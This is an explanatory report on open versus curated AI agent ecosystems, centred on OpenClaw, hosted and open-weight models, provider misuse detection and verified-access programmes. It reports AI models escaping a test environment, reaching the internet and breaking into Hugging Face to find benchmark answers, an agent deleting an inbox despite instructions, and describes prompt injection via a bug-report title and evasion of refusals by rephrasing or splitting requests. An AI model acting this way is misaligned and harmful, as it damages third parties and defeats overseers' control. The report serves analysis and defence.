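# Open and curated AI agent ecosystems: openness, user control and misuse

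## What an agent ecosystem consists of, and what makes it open or curated

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools, over many steps, for a user. For example, an agent can check a user in for a flight on the airline's site, while a chatbot can explain how to do it. To act for the user, an agent needs access that a chatbot does not. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), one popular family of agents requires a key to a language model, the logins for the user's accounts, the user's files, and third-party plugins that connect the agent to other services. People give such agents access to their email and calendars, and some let them trade stocks.

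An agent ecosystem consists of the models, agent software, extensions, registries and outside services that agents depend on. In an open ecosystem, people can run, change and publish parts without a central owner's permission. In a curated ecosystem, an owner decides who may use it, what others may publish and what to remove. The owner can use this power to keep out thieves, but also to keep out competitors, hobbyists and customers with unusual needs. Much of the argument over open and curated agents is about whether protection from thieves justifies giving an owner the power to exclude these other people.

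### The layers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It is a good example because different parties supply its layers.

An agent's model reads a request and works out the next step. OpenClaw doesn't include a model, so users connect one. DeepLearning.AI's *Agents Unleashed*, an early account of the software, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the defaults at that time. Claude Opus is a hosted model, which users can reach only through a provider's servers, so the provider can see and refuse requests. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

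The agent software around the model gives it tools, memory and permissions, and runs its actions. The centre of OpenClaw is a gateway, a server program that runs on the user's own computer or on a virtual machine in the cloud and links the model to chat apps, browser sessions and online services. When the user sends a message from WhatsApp, for example, the gateway passes it to the model with stored notes and a description of the available tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action, until the task is finished or fails. The notes are plain text files. One holds facts about the user, and another, SOUL.md, holds the rules that govern the agent's behaviour. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so an agent can rewrite its own rules.

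Extensions, called skills in OpenClaw, add abilities to an agent. *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents for weaknesses, describes a skill as a script that does the work and a plain-language file that explains how to use the script. The agent looks through the descriptions of the skills it has, picks one that fits and runs it. Dozens of skills come with the software, and many more are on ClawHub, the project's registry (a public catalogue from which users or agents install extensions). Anyone can upload to ClawHub, and some people upload malicious skills. At the time of the study, the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets an agent browse the registry and install skills when it needs them, without the user having to choose them.

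The agent's actions take effect in services owned by other companies, such as mail providers, shops, banks and social networks. The agent accesses these services with the user's credentials. It can connect to them through the Model Context Protocol, among other routes, which the Linux Foundation (2025) describes as a universal standard for connecting AI models to tools, data and applications.

### Openness differs from layer to layer

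People call OpenClaw an open agent. Its licence lets anyone run, change and republish the code, and its registry accepts uploads from anyone. But if an installation sends every request to Claude or GPT, the company providing the model can refuse the requests or close the account. Switching to a Llama model on a home computer removes that company's control without changing the software, the skills or the user's logins. The table shows who can refuse a user at each layer.

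| Layer | OpenClaw with a hosted model | OpenClaw with an open-weight model at home | An agent that one company runs end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's provider | The user | The company |
| Agent software | The user | The user | The company |
| Extensions | The user, who can install from ClawHub or elsewhere | The user, who can install from ClawHub or elsewhere | The company |
| Outside services | Each service | Each service | Each service, and the company |

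ChatGPT Agent and Grok Bot belong in the right-hand column. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) points out that they run tasks on vendor-hosted infrastructure, whereas OpenClaw's self-hosted design leaves users responsible for more of the infrastructure and the security settings. A vendor that runs both the model and the machine the agent uses can log each step, stop a task midway or shut the account. Its customers have less to configure and so fewer chances to make mistakes, but they can't choose the model, and their agent's memory is stored on someone else's servers.

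Many arrangements fit none of the columns. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, but it donated the Model Context Protocol, which it had developed, to a new body under the Linux Foundation, where projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block joined it (*Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*). Anthropic also publishes an official, moderated collection of skills. On ClawHub, which is open, a single command installs a skill, which then runs with all the agent's privileges. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) compares the two collections and finds that neither has a formal mechanism that keeps a running skill to its declared behavior.

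An agent can be open source, self-hosted or free of any gatekeeper without having the other two properties. Open software need not run on the user's own machine. Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* advertises a product in which Kilo hosts OpenClaw for its customers. Microsoft has built Scout, a workplace agent with Microsoft's own security controls, on OpenClaw's code. Nvidia's NemoClaw, by contrast, installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open Nemotron models so that both can run on the customer's hardware.

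### From playground project to foundation

Steinberger spent 13 years building a PDF software company, then left it exhausted. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) draws on an interview in which he said he started OpenClaw because it annoyed him that nothing like it existed. The program began as a WhatsApp relay and then became Clawdbot, a name that led to a dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It was briefly called Moltbot before Steinberger settled on OpenClaw.

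OpenClaw attracted little notice until late January 2026, when someone posted about it on the forum Hacker News. Within days the project had two million visitors, and hobbyists were buying Mac Mini computers dedicated to running their agents. By early February, more than 145,000 people had starred the code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports that the count had passed 360,000 by May, making OpenClaw the sixth most-starred project on the site. People use stars like bookmarks, so the count is a better measure of interest than of use. As a measure of use, the project reported 4.5 million "new claws" a week in the summer of 2026, but it did not define the term.

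On 15 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company. Altman promised that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger wrote on his site, steipete, that he wanted OpenClaw to remain a place for people who "want a way to own their data". Some critics asked whether he was selling out, since much of OpenClaw's appeal was that no large AI company owned it.

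The foundation is now an American non-profit. Its announcement on the OpenClaw site uses the slogan "Your agent, your machine, your rules" and compares its role to that of the bodies behind Linux and Mozilla. It also lists OpenAI as a major donor and leaves technical decisions with Steinberger, who also leads an OpenClaw team inside OpenAI. So the project is less independent of the large companies than the slogan suggests. The licence limits their control, because if OpenAI or the foundation took OpenClaw in a direction its users disliked, anyone could copy the code and continue under another name. But this also makes misuse harder to stop, because nobody can recall copies that have already been released.

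### Misuse by the user and attacks on the user

People can use an agent to cause harm deliberately in two ways. The user may direct it to harm others, which is misuse, or someone else may turn it against the user, which is an attack. Public discussion of agent "security" tends not to distinguish between the two.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a clear case of misuse by the user. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division reported that a Russian-speaking attacker had compromised more than 600 FortiGate security appliances, which guard company networks, in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The attacker used several commercial AI services to plan the work and to find appliances with weak logins. At one point the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, with working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get into further systems. Amazon judged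 the attacker's technical skill to be limited and attributed the success to efficiency and scale. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. The owners of the commercial services could, in principle, have refused to help.

The attack began on 28 January, when someone filed a bug report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, and this report's title contained an instruction to install a package. In this technique, called prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. As a result, thousands of systems ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the machine, without their owners' consent.

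Some harm is accidental, and preventing it depends more on making agents reliable than on defending against people who intend harm. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

The distinction matters because a control against misuse by the user may not stop an attack on the user, and vice versa. A provider can train its model to refuse a request for ransomware, which hinders a criminal customer, but an injected instruction may look harmless. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is a legitimate request when it comes from the user and a theft when it comes from a stranger's web page. Under the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb for such thefts, the "lethal trifecta", an agent is open to data theft if it has private data, reads untrusted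 content and can send messages out, whether or not any request looks harmful. Account bans don't help against injection either, because they fall on the account holder, who in that case is the victim.

OpenClaw's safeguards are designed to protect the operator from other people. The developers write its security guidance for one trusted operator per gateway. Their threat model covers people who message the assistant to trick it or to get at the operator's data, so the first step is to decide who may talk to it. By default, commands from the trusted operator run on the host machine without an approval prompt, which the developers describe in the documentation as intentional. This is a sensible starting point for a personal assistant, whatever one thinks of the software's security record. But if the operator is a criminal, the same setup helps the criminal by keeping other people from interfering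 with the agent.

Controls that users administer themselves can protect them but cannot stop them from misusing an agent, because users who own the machine can switch the controls off. Stopping a user who means harm requires something that user does not control, such as the model provider's servers, the bank's login page or a court. Some measures both protect users and restrain malicious ones. For example, a provider that notices an agent gathering passwords in bulk has reason to step in whether its customer is stealing the passwords or is the victim of the theft.

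### Steinberger's hammer

Steinberger has defended releasing OpenClaw openly. He said in Tokyo in March 2026 that it could not have come from the big companies because they "would have worried too much about what could go wrong". In *AI agent future is coming, OpenClaw creator tells AFP*, Forster raised the possibility of illicit use. Steinberger admitted to some worry but answered that "if you build a hammer… you can hurt yourself", which he did not consider a reason to stop making hammers.

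The hammer comparison is about people who hurt themselves, although the question was about illicit use. It is a fairly good reply to worries about careless or unlucky users, since adults may take risks with their own inboxes. It is much weaker when the harm falls on people who never used the tool, such as the owners of 600 FortiGate appliances.

In that interview, Steinberger was troubled by a "cottage industry" of firms that make OpenClaw simpler to install. He said he had deliberately kept the set-up awkward so that people would stop and learn what prompt injection is and that AI makes mistakes. Willison (2026) had noted an example in February, when the founder of ai.com promised a secure OpenClaw that people could use "without any technical skills", though Willison thought it looked like vaporware. An awkward installation is a modest safeguard. It deters people who lack skill or patience,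 which probably protects some beginners from attacks, but it does not stop skilled and patient people who intend harm.

OpenClaw became easier to install with version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026. The project's post "OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally" named installation as the first thing the team had needed to make easier. The new installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, keys and local models already on the computer, and leaves much of the configuration to a later conversation with the agent. In February, Steinberger had written that an agent "even my mum can use" would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

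The case for curation starts with users who will never do that thinking. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many users install OpenClaw on their personal devices without isolating it. A company that runs the agent can allow only safe settings and fix a flaw for every customer at once. It can also protect third parties, who have no say in how a stranger configures an agent, by refusing a request or closing an account. The FortiGate campaign is a reason not to expect too much of this, because the providers had the power to refuse but did not use it in time. Steinberger's point about timidity also has some merit, since Microsoft and Nvidia released their own versions only after an outsider had shown how many people wanted such an agent. That is decent evidence that openness got the product to the public sooner, though OpenClaw's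 popularity does not establish whether the companies were wrong to worry.

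## Hosted models: how a provider detects and stops misuse

A company that hosts a model can refuse any request, but it has to recognise the request as harmful, and it sees only part of what an agent is doing. Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on a home computer, connects it to a hosted model and types into WhatsApp, "Find the machines on this network that still have their default passwords." Either an office administrator or a thief who has just got into the network might well send that message. The provider has several chances to tell which of them sent it.

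### One request, from account to ban

The request reaches the provider with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to bill. The account is linked to a payment method, an email address or phone number, and a history of past requests. The provider can also see the internet address the request came from, but it still doesn't know who typed the message. If a family shares one agent through a group chat, the provider sees one customer. After OpenAI introduced identity checks for its API, an analyst told IT Brew (2025) that the checks verified the organisation and not the individual user.

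Attackers also use stolen API keys, which makes their requests appear to come from a customer in good standing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, so the attacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners. An OpenClaw installation that calls a hosted model holds a key that could be stolen, and Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw installations among the methods of opportunistic hackers.

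The user accepted the provider's terms by opening the account. Terms don't prevent misuse by themselves, but they give the provider grounds to act when the content of a request is ambiguous. For example, Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and in May 2026 it banned researchers for connecting from an unsupported region. They had been using Claude to redesign toxins, and Anthropic's filters had let most of the work through. An internet address is weak evidence of location, though, because anyone can rent a server in another country, as many of the people Anthropic banned had done.

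Next the model itself reads the request, and its training may lead it to refuse. Since OpenClaw sends the results of earlier steps along with the user's message, the provider may see which machines the agent found and what was in the files it opened. But the provider sees only what the software sends, and the user controls the software, so the user can easily add a false note saying that they are a licensed security tester.

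A Chinese app studio took advantage of this gap. Its instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The deception was in the studio's dating apps, which advertised their members as human and charged for messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to talk with at least 25,000 people.

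Trained refusals work better against people who state their purpose. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but it was less consistent when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking requests. In another case, Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese "stability maintenance" operation, but after the user rephrased the request, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

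Providers therefore also run classifiers, programs trained to recognise dangerous content, on the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI says its filters may block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and an agent may get an error code instead of its next step. Classifiers work well when the subject is rare and dangerous. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used Claude for weeks, over thousands of messages, but only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the filters on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help. Misuse involving passwords and network scans is harder to detect, because administrators and thieves make requests in the same words.

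If a request passes every filter, the provider may still find it later in its logs. Investigators can also connect requests that looked harmless one at a time. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write missile guidance software and split the work across many sessions so that no single one revealed its purpose, but Anthropic's investigators connected the sessions. They could not have connected work that the group sent to another company's model or ran on its own computers. Providers also agree to keep no record of some business customers' requests. To hide the content of its traffic, a platform for virologists sent it through a service with such an agreement.

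Logging reduces honest users' privacy, because the provider's staff may read whatever the agent sends. For example, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, and reports that those requests contained live passwords for a Russian government database. A personal agent with access to someone's mail and files sends equally private material every day.

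When a provider decides an account is abusive, it can warn the user, demand proof of identity or close the account. Closing the account cuts off the provider's model, but the user of a self-hosted agent can connect another one. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped the engineering work but did not affect the platform itself, because it runs on local models.

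The most drastic measure is to withdraw a model from everyone. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that people could use prompts to get around Fable's safeguards on hacking (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). This was possible only because the models run on Anthropic's servers. A self-hosted agent that relies on a hosted model can therefore lose it suddenly because of what someone else did with it.

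### What providers say they caught

OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when its public reporting began, and October 2025. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to study. Both figures cover only misuse that the companies detected, so they do not measure how much misuse there is. A rise in bans could mean that crime has risen or that detection has improved. Anthropic also chose the cases in its September 2026 report for being notable and new, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

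They are still the best available view of what people try. The cases include espionage, extortion, propaganda, surveillance of dissidents, romance fraud, weapons software and attempts to copy the models themselves. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that criminals "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Anthropic's cases from 2026 also rely on familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, but agents now do much more of the work. A Russian espionage group used agents to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products began to detect it. Several attackers combined hosted models with PentAGI, a public agent framework for breaking into systems, or with software derived from it.

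The table gives six of Anthropic's cases.

| Case | How Anthropic noticed | Reported extent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virologists covert access to models | A filter blocked a grant application about making chikungunya virus more transmissible | Dozens of researchers | Access again within days, later under new identities |
| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | Daily broadcasts | Account removed; no return reported |
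| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | Tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its own service | Batches of 50 posts | Account removed; no return reported |
| Fabricated news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic's own investigation | 29 accounts, at least 1,500 headlines | Anthropic expects new accounts |
| Missile guidance software in Yemen | Anthropic's own investigation | Three weapons programmes, one apparently failed rocket test | The group already had simulation tools that work offline |
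| Alibaba's copying of Claude's reasoning | Not stated | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | After one pool of accounts was banned, traffic moved to another |

Although providers can read users' requests, outside help matters more than one might expect. Besides the tips in the table, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes how the company linked a group of malware developers to Russian-speaking criminals because the developers posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. Some users also revealed who they were. The Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to hide, but they told Claude where they worked.

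A refused request can also lead a provider to investigate. ChatGPT refused to help a user connected with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports, which OpenAI used to identify a much larger effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

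The reports seldom say how long an operation ran before anyone noticed, but when they do, it was often weeks. Extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the hacktivist was active for a month. The harm can happen much faster. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from first access to bulk theft in hours, and Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on a family of viruses that includes smallpox for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. Review after the fact can end a campaign, but it can't retrieve documents or data the user already has.

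Banned users tend to come back or go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports the return of a propaganda operation, probably of Russian origin, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. The operator of the virology platform changed its software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of that code because the operator had described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

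Bans and filters do have some effect. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Pushing people onto a weaker model is useful if the stronger one would have helped them more, as it probably would have in the bird flu case. It is much less useful if another company offers an equally good model with looser filters, so the effectiveness of each provider's safeguards depends partly on what its competitors allow.

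### Stronger capabilities for verified users

Filters that can't distinguish an administrator's requests from a thief's also hinder the administrator's work. Providers have responded by checking who the customer is and relaxing the filters for those who pass. OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two levels. As of November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while reduced refusals on the stronger Astra model require Daybreak Red.

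An individual applicant needs a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key that connects to a computer (OpenAI). The applicant must also pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key makes a verified account harder to steal, which matters because Anthropic has seen criminals try to reach restricted models through such programmes. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the workspace they will use. Under the contract, customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the programme's terms. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt.

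A self-hosted agent is not shut out as such. It can send requests through OpenAI's API from an approved project, provided that each request carries the right Daybreak setting. Some blocks remain even then. But many people who might want an open agent for security work will not qualify:

- Daybreak excludes under-18s and people in regions where OpenAI does not offer it.
- Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, so a volunteer who looks for flaws uninvited is outside the rules.
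- Members may not pass the access on to customers or build it into a product (OpenAI). A small firm that sells a security agent therefore can't run it on Daybreak for its clients.

When OpenAI turns down an applicant, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Even approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

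OpenAI writes on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A document check only establishes who someone is, so a dishonest employee of a real security company would pass it.

The difficulty is clearer in biology. After the toxin cases, Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such research and prevent its harms, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities. These programmes would rely on evidence about the account and the institution, and on records of what users do. Yet the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, so an identity check would have confirmed their story, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. The chikungunya application worried Anthropic because of its content and because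 a military institute was to do the work.

A provider that runs such a programme therefore has to judge institutions and, in practice, countries. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule based on country or employer excludes those civilian scientists along with the few whose work is dangerous. This may be justified for research on pandemic viruses, but it is harder to defend for routine biology.

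### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a widely used site for sharing open-weight models and datasets. In July 2026 its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged an intrusion into the company's internal systems. An AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

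The company's investigators first tried to use hosted language models to read the record of the attack. The record was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. To a provider, an investigator who submits an attacker's commands for analysis looks much like the attacker.

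The investigators ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai outside China), on Hugging Face's own machines. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded actions and helped them reconstruct the timeline, trace which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, when they would have expected it to take days. The analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials in the record outside the company, as it would have if a hosted model had accepted the work.

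Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident. It added that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, went further. He wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but his account of what happened is not in dispute.

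At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had carried out the attack. It thought the model might be open-weight, or a hosted one that someone had jailbroken. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that ask an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. No human had told them to attack the company, so this was neither misuse by a customer nor the work of an outside attacker. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses for customers in order to measure the models' full capabilities.

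OpenAI published the full findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was not confined to research, played a smaller part. OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this may be slightly optimistic because the people who made the estimate already knew what to look for.

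An OpenAI team had seen warning signs in late May, when agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what these signs meant. Hugging Face, working partly with an open-weight model, found and stopped the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI, which owned the closed models, knew of it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

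Nobody outside OpenAI could download the research model or open an account to use it, but keeping it closed did not prevent the harm. Account checks, filters and bans apply to customers, and OpenAI's own staff could run the model without them. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is right that the safeguards were off on purpose and that the incident therefore reveals little about how a customer-facing model behaves. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This supports having safeguards and suggests that a provider should also apply them to its own experiments.

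OpenAI has since moved in that direction. It took the research model out of use and paused some training. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Two US representatives cited the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government order. It would also require incident reports, but only for events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this incident began in a structured test.

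OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its verified-access programme. That may help in a future investigation, but it would not have unblocked Claude, which belongs to a different company. OpenAI reviews applications before granting access, so a company that applies during a break-in may not get an answer in time. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises security teams to test their hosted model on real malicious material before they need it, and to keep an open-weight model on their own machines.

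## Open-weight models: what changes when anyone can download the model

Hugging Face could finish its investigation because it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where no provider could refuse the work. A criminal who downloads the same model has the same freedom. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) can no longer control what people do with them.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of the chances to stop misuse that it would have if it hosted the model. It can't see requests, so it can't notice an agent collecting passwords or connect one suspicious session with the next, and it has no accounts to close. It can publish a better filter, but only people who want it will install it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that users can trivially disable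 any filter that comes with the weights.

The developer also cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could delete the files from its own page, but other people would still have copies and could share them.

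Trained refusals come with the weights, but a determined user can remove them. People have already published thousands of open text models with refusals deliberately disabled, so a newcomer often doesn't have to do the work. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the price of removing refusals from GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, at about $1,200.

Many users want a model that nobody else controls. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* People can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to a particular task and pay only for computing. Privacy matters a lot to someone with a personal agent, because the agent can read years of mail without sending any of it to an AI company. The model also stays the same until its owner changes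 it, and nobody can withdraw it in the way the US government withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026.

Some safety research also requires the weights, since researchers can't examine a model's internals if they can reach it only through a company's servers. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, outside researchers could study a system close to the best of its time without asking its developer for access.

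But because nobody can change a downloaded model remotely, nobody can repair it remotely either. If someone discovers wording that makes a model obey instructions hidden in emails, the provider of a hosted model can fix the weakness for every customer. People who run a downloaded copy keep the weakness until they replace the model, and many won't hear about it.

### Marginal risk

The danger of releasing a model depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds very little, because criminals have plenty of other ways to get them. The marginal risk is higher for synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that the people who make these images mostly use modified open-weight image models. A hosted service could have refused their requests.

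In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a six-step way to estimate marginal risk. The first step is to define a specific threat, because "cybercrime" is too broad to investigate. An example is a thief with little skill who uses a self-hosted agent to break into small firms that are behind on their software updates. The second step is to find out what this thief can already do with hosted models, public attack code and existing open models. The third is to examine existing defences, such as updates, monitoring and the police. The fourth is to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm the thief could do despite those defences with the new model but could not do before. The fifth is to ask how hard and expensive it would be to defend against the new attacks. The release matters much less if small firms can block them by turning on automatic updates than if every firm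 needs a security team. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate.

How much an open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse depends largely on which existing tools it is compared with. Comparing it with a hosted model of equal skill can understate the added risk, because the hosted model has filters and its provider can ban users who misuse it. Comparing each new open-weight model only with the last one can also understate the risk, because small increases can add up to a large change within a year. Since nobody can recall the earlier models, the baseline only rises.

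OpenAI attempted such an estimate before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company assumed that criminals would modify the model, so they trained it themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It did not advance much beyond the open-weight models people could already download, though it was perhaps slightly better at biology. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

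The developer was testing its own product and wanted to release it, but the method was sound because it measured the model a criminal would have, rather than the version that refuses harmful requests. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in March 2026, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The reassuring result from OpenAI's test covered one model in the summer of 2025, and it is weak evidence about releases in 2026. That model was weaker than o3, which was a good sign when o3 was near the frontier. Since then, open-weight models have gained hacking skills that no model, open or closed, had when OpenAI ran its test.

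### How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones

AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the leading candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking, and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well.

Most of the evidence came from 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. The easiest 18 suit someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, while the hardest eight are for people with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as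 Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it came out seven months before V4-Pro.

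AISI estimated from these results that the lag was 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI did not buy the open models' computing from their developers, so the real costs may differ. At the advertised prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which may make up for V4-Pro's higher failure rate.

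AISI acknowledges that its study probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more capable than it is. AISI used only a few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The results cover only hacking and don't carry over to other fields, such as biology. AISI also warned that the results do not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in skill that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

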